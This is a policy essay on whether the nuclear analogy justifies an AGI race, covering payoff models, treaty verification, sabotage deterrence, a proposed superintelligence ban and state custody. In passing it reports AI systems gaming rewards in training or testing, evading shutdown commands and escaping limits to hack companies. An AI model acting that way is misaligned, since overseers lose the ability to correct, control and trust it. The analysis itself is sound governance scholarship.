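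An advocate of racing could also accept all of these dangers and still favor it, for fear that China will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman themselves illustrate the problem. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build it instead if the United States stops. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead and take the smaller risk. The dangers of racing are therefore not enough reason to stop unless the United States can also affect what China does.

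### A worked example

In a game-theory model, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, using numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Higher numbers are better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call an AGI race inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

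The 4 assumes that a country racing alone would probably win and enjoy the prize. But it might lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Suppose those risks reduce the value of racing alone to 2:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Now a country whose rival holds back should hold back too, because shared restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth only 2. If the rival races, racing is still better. Each country therefore does best by matching the other, and both prefer shared restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same result with smaller changes to the payoffs. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring dominance, and raise the value of shared restraint to 5, because the two countries could also cooperate on safety.

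How much trust would restraint take? Call the chance that the rival holds back *p*. In the second table, holding back is worth 3*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Other numbers give other answers:

| Shared restraint | Racing alone | Racing together | Restraint alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
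| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The last row uses Katzke and Futerman's own numbers. They conclude that countries could cooperate even if their means of checking on each other were "far from perfect". But that conclusion follows from setting the value of shared restraint at 10, and nobody can measure that value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful. The order is enough to show that restraint can be sensible, but not how much trust it would require.

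### What the numbers leave out

The tables leave out how either country would learn what the other was doing. This is the main practical problem in a trust dilemma, because a government that wants to hold back may still race if it suspects its rival is racing.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a treaty. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and they would add outside auditors, whistleblower protections, and chips that can report how they are used. They recognize that inspections can reveal military secrets, which is one reason the Baruch Plan failed, but they think a treaty could avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest AI projects.

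Satellites can find data centers but can't show what the computers inside are doing. Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could distinguish civilian from military use, though he thinks special hardware and careful accounting for every large group of chips might help. Katzke and Futerman assume that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That was more plausible when they wrote, because companies now train general-purpose models in some of the largest data centers ever built, and the same work could lead to superintelligence without anyone announcing it as the goal. Both papers acknowledge that better algorithms may also eventually make smaller data centers sufficient.

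Inspectors would also have to catch cheating quickly. Aschenbrenner's objection to arms control is that a few months of cheating could be decisive, and this is his best reply to Katzke and Futerman. They would probably answer that a country has little reason to cheat if winning is so dangerous. That requires each government to be convinced of the danger and to believe that the other is convinced too. A president who puts the risk of losing control at 1% might value winning more highly than his advisers do.

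The value of racing alone is also disputable, because a country whose rival is actually holding back has no need to hurry. It could test each system carefully, which would make a loss of control less likely and racing alone more attractive. The danger of war would remain, because the rival would probably stop holding back once it found out that the other country was racing. The sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman fear could also happen without a rival. Still, their case for restraint is weaker if the country racing alone would proceed carefully than if it would rush.

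Finally, the tables treat each country as a single decision-maker. American companies are racing each other regardless of what the government wants, so the US could hold back only if the government made those companies hold back.

### The Lowy Institute's "suicide region"

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes many of the same dangers but expects the race to happen anyway. It argues that AGI would reward the first mover far more than the bomb did. The Soviet Union could catch up after 1949, and the two sides then deterred each other, but the first state to build AGI could keep its monopoly almost forever. Each government would therefore feel pressure to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other could. The article calls this the "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing would both know that the technology might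 destroy them but would be more afraid of coming second.

The term "suicide region" comes from David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his model, two competitors watch the value of AGI change over time and decide when to deploy it. A catastrophe would hurt both of them, whoever caused it, so the risk counts equally against going first and going second and cancels out when a competitor compares the two. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains, a bigger potential disaster does not change the value of AGI at which the competitors start to race, but it does raise the value AGI would need to have to be worth the risk. The suicide region, where both race even though they expect to lose by it, lies between these two values and grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

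The second table above shows why. Suppose the rival races, and this adds a shared disaster that lowers both countries' payoffs by 5, whatever the other country does. For the other country, racing is then worth −4 and holding back −5, so racing is still better by 1. A shared danger therefore gives neither country a reason to stop once it is sure the other will continue.

Tan's model is therefore less opposed to "The Manhattan Trap" than it first appears. In both, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Katzke and Futerman think governments can build enough trust to avoid that situation, while the Lowy Institute article says governments cannot rely on trust and must change the game itself. Outside inspection and penalties for racing would change it, so even this disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

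The claim that the winner would hold an almost endless monopoly is harder to accept. The winner would have to stop every other nuclear power from building AGI for decades without starting a nuclear war. If Fearon is right about deterrence, it could not do that safely. Coming second would then be a serious but survivable disadvantage, and countries would have much less reason to launch a dangerous system to come first.

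### Three ways to lose

In an October 2026 assessment, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, say an American race to superintelligence could go badly in three ways: China could win, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of what they built.

Advocates of racing tend to overlook the possibility of losing. At most one country can come first, and an American crash program could push China into a race it does not seem to have joined yet.

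They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that war would break out. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. An attack also might not work. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. China's claim to Taiwan, with its chip factories, adds to the danger.

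This seems the more realistic account. The argument in "The Manhattan Trap" depends on governments fully understanding superintelligence, but real ones may understand it only partly and rather late. Their disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it could also make them careless about control, and Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst of the three dangers. They cite the survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043, and recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward in training or testing.

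Winning might not end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, including misuse by a small group and a gradual, unintended handover of decisions to machines. Making an AI system do what its owner wants would prevent only one of the five, a takeover by the system itself.

Rendall and colleagues are also skeptical of Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead to work on safety. The plan would require the United States to reach superintelligence without being attacked, then either frighten China into accepting American rules or overthrow its government without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety agreement once it had won. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The talks with Beijing in November 2026 suggest slightly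 more interest, but they do not yet show that Washington would give up part of a lead.

### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that moving faster could make the world safer by shortening the period before AGI arrives, which would leave less time for a fatal mistake. She thinks this period is the most dangerous because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went from one crisis to another.

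Kreps thinks that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade or how sanctions might lead to fighting. She expects rivals that use similar simulations to be less likely to misread each other. Under her proposal, countries and companies would keep their own systems and agree on common ways to test them.

But Kreps is defending a fast and open race. She assumes that governments can see how well each other's models perform and roughly how much computing power went into them. A Manhattan Project would hide both. She also says that countries should treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Her argument therefore gives little support to the commission's proposal, even if she is right about speed.

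She may also be too hopeful that AGI would end the uncertainty. Progress would continue after AGI arrived, and each government would still wonder what the other was building next. A government might also suspect that its rival had adjusted a simulation to mislead it. In the Cold War example, the missile gap disappeared because American intelligence improved, not because of faster missile production.

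Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because competitors in a hurry skip precautions. Kreps can answer this only if the competitors stay open with each other while they hurry, and she admits that a country that shares information could fall behind one that hides it. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 could provide some of the openness she wants without requiring either country to speed up.

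## What other policies have been drawn from the nuclear comparison?

The case for racing to build AGI draws on the few years when the United States was trying to build a nuclear bomb before Germany could. Later decades brought inspections, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, air strikes on reactors and laws about who may own a bomb. People have based AI policies on each of these, and most would slow AGI down or restrict who controls it.

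### An inspection agency for AI

In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer. He called for an international institution to govern AI, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Sam Altman and two colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2023.

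President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it opened in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine, and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes inspections of civil sites, such as power plants and research reactors, in countries without nuclear weapons. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* points out that some AI proposals draw explicitly on Eisenhower's scheme. The scheme is appealing because countries get something in return for what they give up.

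Most countries accepted this bargain by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had expected eight more countries to have the bomb by 1973, and many others to follow as it got cheaper. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how this prospect pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership, with serious negotiations starting in 1965. Of McNamara's eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. The result was far better than McNamara had feared, though American military protection explains some of it.

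The inspections are a form of accounting. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and compare what goes into a plant with what comes out. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it tries to detect a loss of that size before the material could be made into a weapon.

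Inspection works only at sites the inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared facilities, and the agency won broader powers as a result. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

### What the inspectors would count

AI development has no material like plutonium to track, so most proposals would count advanced chips and inspect the data centers that hold them. A treaty would also need a threshold equivalent to the eight kilograms used for plutonium. One candidate is 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra checks. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 2,900 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% of full speed, the rate Berg and Ho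 assumed in their estimate of a national AGI project.

Inspectors would struggle to find 2,900 chips among the millions that Nvidia has sold. The treaty could instead set its limit at the size of the largest training run known in July 2025, about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take more than 100,000 of the same chips and be much harder to hide. But then it would not cover smaller models that better methods had made just as dangerous.

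Inspectors would also have to find out how the chips had been used. A reactor's fuel holds traces of how the reactor was run, but a chip that has been used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used all year to answer customers' questions. Chips that report their own use might help, if inspectors could trust that nobody had tampered with them.

AI Frontiers published the objections of two authors who think the whole approach is mistaken. They give three reasons:

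- AI is useful for almost everything, while the most important use of nuclear technology is weapons.
- No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
- Even a crude, old-fashioned atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

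The second reason is weaker than it looks. Uranium is fairly common, as Leslie Groves learned too late. The difficult part is enriching it or making plutonium. That takes rare industrial skill, as does making advanced chips. AI Frontiers itself notes that one Taiwanese company dominates chip production and depends on machines from one Dutch company. In the short run, chips may be as good a point of control as enrichment plants have been.

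The point about algorithms is much stronger. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium in a bomb within a fairly narrow range, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit as methods improved, and each cut would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

The authors would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for airlines, or the US Food and Drug Administration. Such bodies would suit most of today's AI but would do little about a race to superintelligence. The authors call superintelligence an unproven concept, though they accept that a breakthrough might give its owner a lasting first-mover advantage. A lot of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will become, and people who expect superintelligence soon will probably not be reassured by standards like those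 for aviation.

Others would borrow only parts of nuclear policy. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* compares AI export controls to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate their sales of nuclear technology. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, focuses more on how treaties helped make nuclear weapons taboo. A taboo against letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised, for example, would not require counting chips, though governments would still want to know who was breaking it.

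### Leading first and making rules later

Another version of non-proliferation begins with a race. The Glittering Eye's *Is Artificial Intelligence Like Nuclear Weapons* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who describes one approach as letting the United States get a lead in AI and then hoping it can enforce tolerable norms on everybody else. He thinks this is obviously better than trying to get all countries to hold back together.

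The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports his argument. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, so it favors those that tested early. But five countries qualified, and the treaty gave the first of them no extra rights.

The timing also weakens his argument. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had the only bombs. Negotiators succeeded two decades later, when the Soviet Union could destroy American cities and both governments wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That fits Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion that an agreement was more likely between countries of roughly equal strength.

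### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy". They used the nuclear comparison to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI, because they expected rivals to sabotage one. Hendrycks had used the comparison in 2023 to argue for cooperation.

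They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Their reasoning resembles that of "The Manhattan Trap", though it relies more on threats and less on trust. A country that built a superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and they would all suffer if it lost control. The other countries therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference with its computers to physical attacks on its data centers. A government that knows this should see little point in trying for a monopoly.

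Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation, so each country must be able to strike back after an attack and know who attacked it. Under MAIM, a country acts before the dangerous system exists, and its threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

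They think governments will make such threats whatever anyone recommends, so they mostly advise on how to make the threats less dangerous. They say countries should state what would alarm them, start with mild measures and escalate only in stages, and accept inspections of data centers. They present the arrangement as a way to get through some years until governments can agree on something more stable.

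*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race could lead to war. Critics of MAIM have focused on whether countries could see what their rivals were doing, where they would draw the line, and what would happen after a country crossed it.

#### Seeing the other side's progress

A country can't sabotage a project at the right moment if it doesn't know how far along it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. The important advance might be a better training method known to only a few researchers. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early.

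Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They also point out that states need little encouragement to spy on each other's AI projects.

They are partly right, because two governments racing in secret would have the same problem without MAIM. But a government that has announced what it will attack must decide whether a rival's project qualifies, and it may feel it has to act on doubtful evidence to keep its threats believable. Under a sabotage doctrine, a mistake like Arthur Compton's about Germany could start a conflict.

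#### Where the line is

The event Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no people involved. This is a better target than AGI, which they consider too vague a threshold to build a threat on. (The commission had asked Congress to fund a race to exactly that threshold.)

David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. They reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that inspections could support drawing the line earlier, with a wider margin of safety.

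Another difficulty is that full automation will probably arrive gradually. A foreign spy might find it very hard to tell a laboratory where people still make the important decisions from one where they only approve the AI's decisions, and even the staff might disagree about which kind they work in.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable point, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A recursion would also be harder to notice than a blackout, because it would take place inside a company's computers. Regular talks, perhaps within the dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in 2026, could clear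 up some of the uncertainty.

#### Whether the threat would work

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. A country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and an attempt to build it costs 10. If the government expects sabotage to succeed 80% of the time, it still has a 20% chance of gaining 100, so the attempt is worth 20 on average, twice its cost. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile.

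Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that the objection understates the drawbacks of an attempt. The government would have to protect its project heavily, which would take resources away from research, and it would face harsher measures each time it ignored a warning. They add that even a government determined to continue might choose safer methods if those drew fewer attacks. This answers the objection, but only by relying on escalation between two nuclear powers, which is what the other critics fear.

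The historical record is not very encouraging for MAIM. During the Second World War, Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, mostly after Germany had given up on a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret program. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union's program and later, in the early 1960s, China's, but decided against both. To carry out a threat against data centers in China or the United States, a government would have to do something that no government has yet done to a major nuclear power, though covert interference is easier to imagine than bombing.

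MAIM also partly conflicts with the usual advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, while Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted security that Chinese spies could not get through. A company can make a model hard to copy without putting the data center inside a mountain, but defenses that keep out thieves would also keep out many saboteurs, leaving rivals with fewer options short of physical attack.

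### A ban on superintelligence

Treaties and threats would not by themselves stop American companies from racing each other. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop them with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced in the Senate and the House three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

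The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train or modify an "advanced" system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this would generally mean a system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The leading companies' largest training runs are far above that limit, so the pause would cover their main work. After the pause, they would need the department's approval before releasing a model.

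In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little loose, because since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. Under the bill, a company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced, permanent closure. The long prison sentences are for decision-makers and for people outside companies who act recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

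#### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to the usual definition of AGI. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. The launch could have been a crime if the bill had already been law and the company's president was right about AGI.

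By September 23 the sponsors had narrowed the description to AI that exceeds people "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the ban also covers systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists some of these signs: evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and improving themselves.

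Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues for the bill largely by citing incidents in which existing models escaped their limits and hacked other companies. The sponsors could reply that these are the systems they mean to control, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. But a law with 20-year sentences needs a clearer boundary. Prosecutors in a nuclear case can show the jury a bomb or the material for one, whereas a model's ability to attack computers may depend on what tools someone gives it.

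#### Whether one country should go first

Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause may be necessary, possibly for years. He has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Other critics say that slowing American companies would make the country less competitive.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. A country that had already stopped its own companies might be more believable when it asked others to stop, but it would have less to offer in exchange because it had already made its main concession. A ban that took effect only once China adopted a similar one would avoid this problem, but it might never take effect.

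Nuclear history is also an odd precedent for a total ban. American law bars private citizens from building nuclear weapons, but the government went on to build tens of thousands of them. A closer precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlawed a whole class of weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program.

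The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The day after the Democrats' midterm victory, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda (her post is in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

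### State custody

The remaining policy concerns who should control AI rather than how fast it is developed. It came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use". In late February the government said it would stop working with Anthropic and label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that Anthropic said had never before been applied to an American company.

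Ben Thompson responded a few days later with *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Thompson asked what would follow if Amodei meant it. He argued that no government would let a private company build nuclear weapons and then tell the armed forces how they could use them. If AI becomes that powerful, he argued, a company that insists on the final say over its use is building a rival to the state. Thompson concluded that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

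Thompson says that current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the armed forces, and that he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He also distinguishes his argument from a more principled one by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who thinks elected leaders, not corporate executives, should decide how a democracy fights. Thompson agrees, but his own argument is that people with guns will not tolerate an independent power, whatever anyone thinks of democracy.

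Birchtree's blog post *What are you going to do, stop me?* objects to the technology writer Thompson endorsing a claim that rests on who can use force. A prediction that the government will crush a company is no reason to think it should. Thompson does more than describe how states behave, since he also says he would prefer the government to hold this power.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a point that applies better to Luckey. People can care about both who makes a decision and what the decision will be, and weighing one against the other isn't hypocritical. Someone can believe that elected officials should control the armed forces and still think a supplier may refuse to help those officials watch their own citizens.

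The nuclear comparison is least helpful on surveillance. Nobody can use an atomic bomb to read a country's private messages, so nuclear custody laws never had to address the problem. Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance and wants Congress to pass new laws. But Amodei's complaint was that the law had not caught up yet, and Thompson does not say what should happen until it does.

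The government did not act as if custody was the issue, either. On the day it broke with Anthropic, it reached an agreement with OpenAI, another private company with a comparable model. If AI already needed to be treated like nuclear weapons, changing suppliers would not have been enough. In September 2026, Trump and Amodei both signed the voluntary accord on superintelligence, which was far from either outcome Thompson had described.

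Thompson accepts the nuclear comparison only in part. He favors open-source AI, partly because he thinks closed systems would give their owners unimaginable power and partly because he thinks AI will be the best defense against AI. Someone who took the comparison literally would oppose publishing the designs. But he extends it to China in a way that recalls MAIM. He argues that if AI is as decisive as Amodei believes, and American export controls keep China from getting it, China's best move may be to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make everyone's chips.

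After 1945, the US government had the bomb but still had to decide which officials should control it. Congress spent much of 1946 deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy, and it created a civilian commission that owned the country's fissile material. State custody of AI would raise the same question, along with the one Anthropic asked about what those officials may do.

The table sets these policies beside the crash program that the commission recommended.

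| Policy | What it takes from nuclear history | Does it assume that being first is valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash program | The wartime race against Germany | Yes |
| International agency or treaty | IAEA inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, although the treaty favored countries that already had the bomb |
| Lead first, make rules later | The American head start and the later rules against proliferation | Yes, as a way to set the rules |
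| MAIM | Mutual deterrence and attacks on nuclear programs | Yes, which is why rivals would sabotage the leader |
| Ban on superintelligence | Criminal penalties for unauthorized weapons work | No, because it treats the technology as a danger to whoever builds it |
| State custody | Government control of the bomb | Not necessarily, because it concerns who commands AI within a country |

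## Does hearing the nuclear comparison make people want to race?

Most of the policies people have drawn from nuclear history would slow AI down, so the nuclear comparison doesn't make everyone want to race, but it could still make a race more likely overall. The most relevant experiment, from 2018, tested ordinary Americans rather than officials and did not separate the effect of mentioning the bomb from the effect of the rest of its messages. Most of the other evidence shows what people said and when, which is a poor guide to what changed their minds.

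### How historical comparisons affect decisions

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he argued that a historical analogy helps a policymaker define the situation, judge what is at stake and choose a response. It also helps the policymaker judge whether that response will work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong.

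Many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion in 1950. The comparison suggested that they were facing foreign aggression rather than a civil war, and that sending troops would work. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces approached its border. Khong thinks the comparison helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over the much heavier attack that some of his generals wanted. George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead compared the war to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, and advised Johnson to stay out.

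Skeptics think leaders decide first and then pick an analogy to win support for the decision. Khong replied that Johnson's advisers also used the Korean analogy in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that it explained why they chose the particular option they did. His test requires private records, and the US-China commission has not published its discussions, so nobody outside the commission can apply the test to the AGI recommendation yet.

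Experiments can get around this problem. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had political science students read about an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. One version contained trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and another of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention but didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to that war. A comparison may therefore influence people without their noticing. But the students knew nothing else about the crisis and had no responsibility for the result, so officials might react less strongly.

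### Two sentences about the bomb

"AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons" and "We need a Manhattan Project for AI" both refer to the bomb, but on Khong's account they serve very different functions.

| | "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons" | "We need a Manhattan Project for AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | A technology that could kill a great many people | An enemy who might get the technology first |
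| Rivals | None mentioned. Other countries could be enemies, fellow victims or partners in a treaty | At least one, probably already at work |
| Speed | Nothing about speed, though danger is often a reason to go slowly | As fast as possible, even if that wastes money |
| Victory | No winner mentioned | The project succeeds and the war ends |
| What to do | Left to the hearer | Build it |

The Manhattan Project sentence also suggests encouraging answers to Khong's other questions. The original project succeeded only about three years after the Army took charge. Few people doubt that the scientists had a good reason to start, because the enemy was Hitler. Hardly anyone remembers it as a project that might have lost control of its invention. A hearer who knows only the popular version will not consider that the German program had already stopped, or that the Soviets had their own bomb four years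 after the Americans.

Believing that AI is dangerous leads a person to support a crash program only if they also believe that a rival will build the technology anyway and that having it first offers protection. Alexander Karp and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for both beliefs. The question for this section is whether people who hear only the warning tend to add those beliefs themselves.

### An experiment on arms-race messages

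Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov carried out in June 2018. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search for favorable results afterwards.

Everyone in the arms-race experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

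- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council, who likened China's effort to the American success with nuclear weapons and called it a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

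They then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's study that covers this experiment, reports that Americans weakly agreed with both policies. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Many people evidently saw no conflict between the two.

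Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced support for investing in military AI, although the size of the reduction is uncertain. The chapter reports 27%, while the study's summary says support fell "slightly". The 27% may describe a shift along the answer scale rather than a fall in the number of people who agreed. Neither the official's call to stay ahead of China nor the Hawking article had a detectable effect.

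A warning made people less supportive of military AI, and an explicit argument for racing did not make them more supportive, even though it mentioned a Manhattan Project. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings make people want to race.

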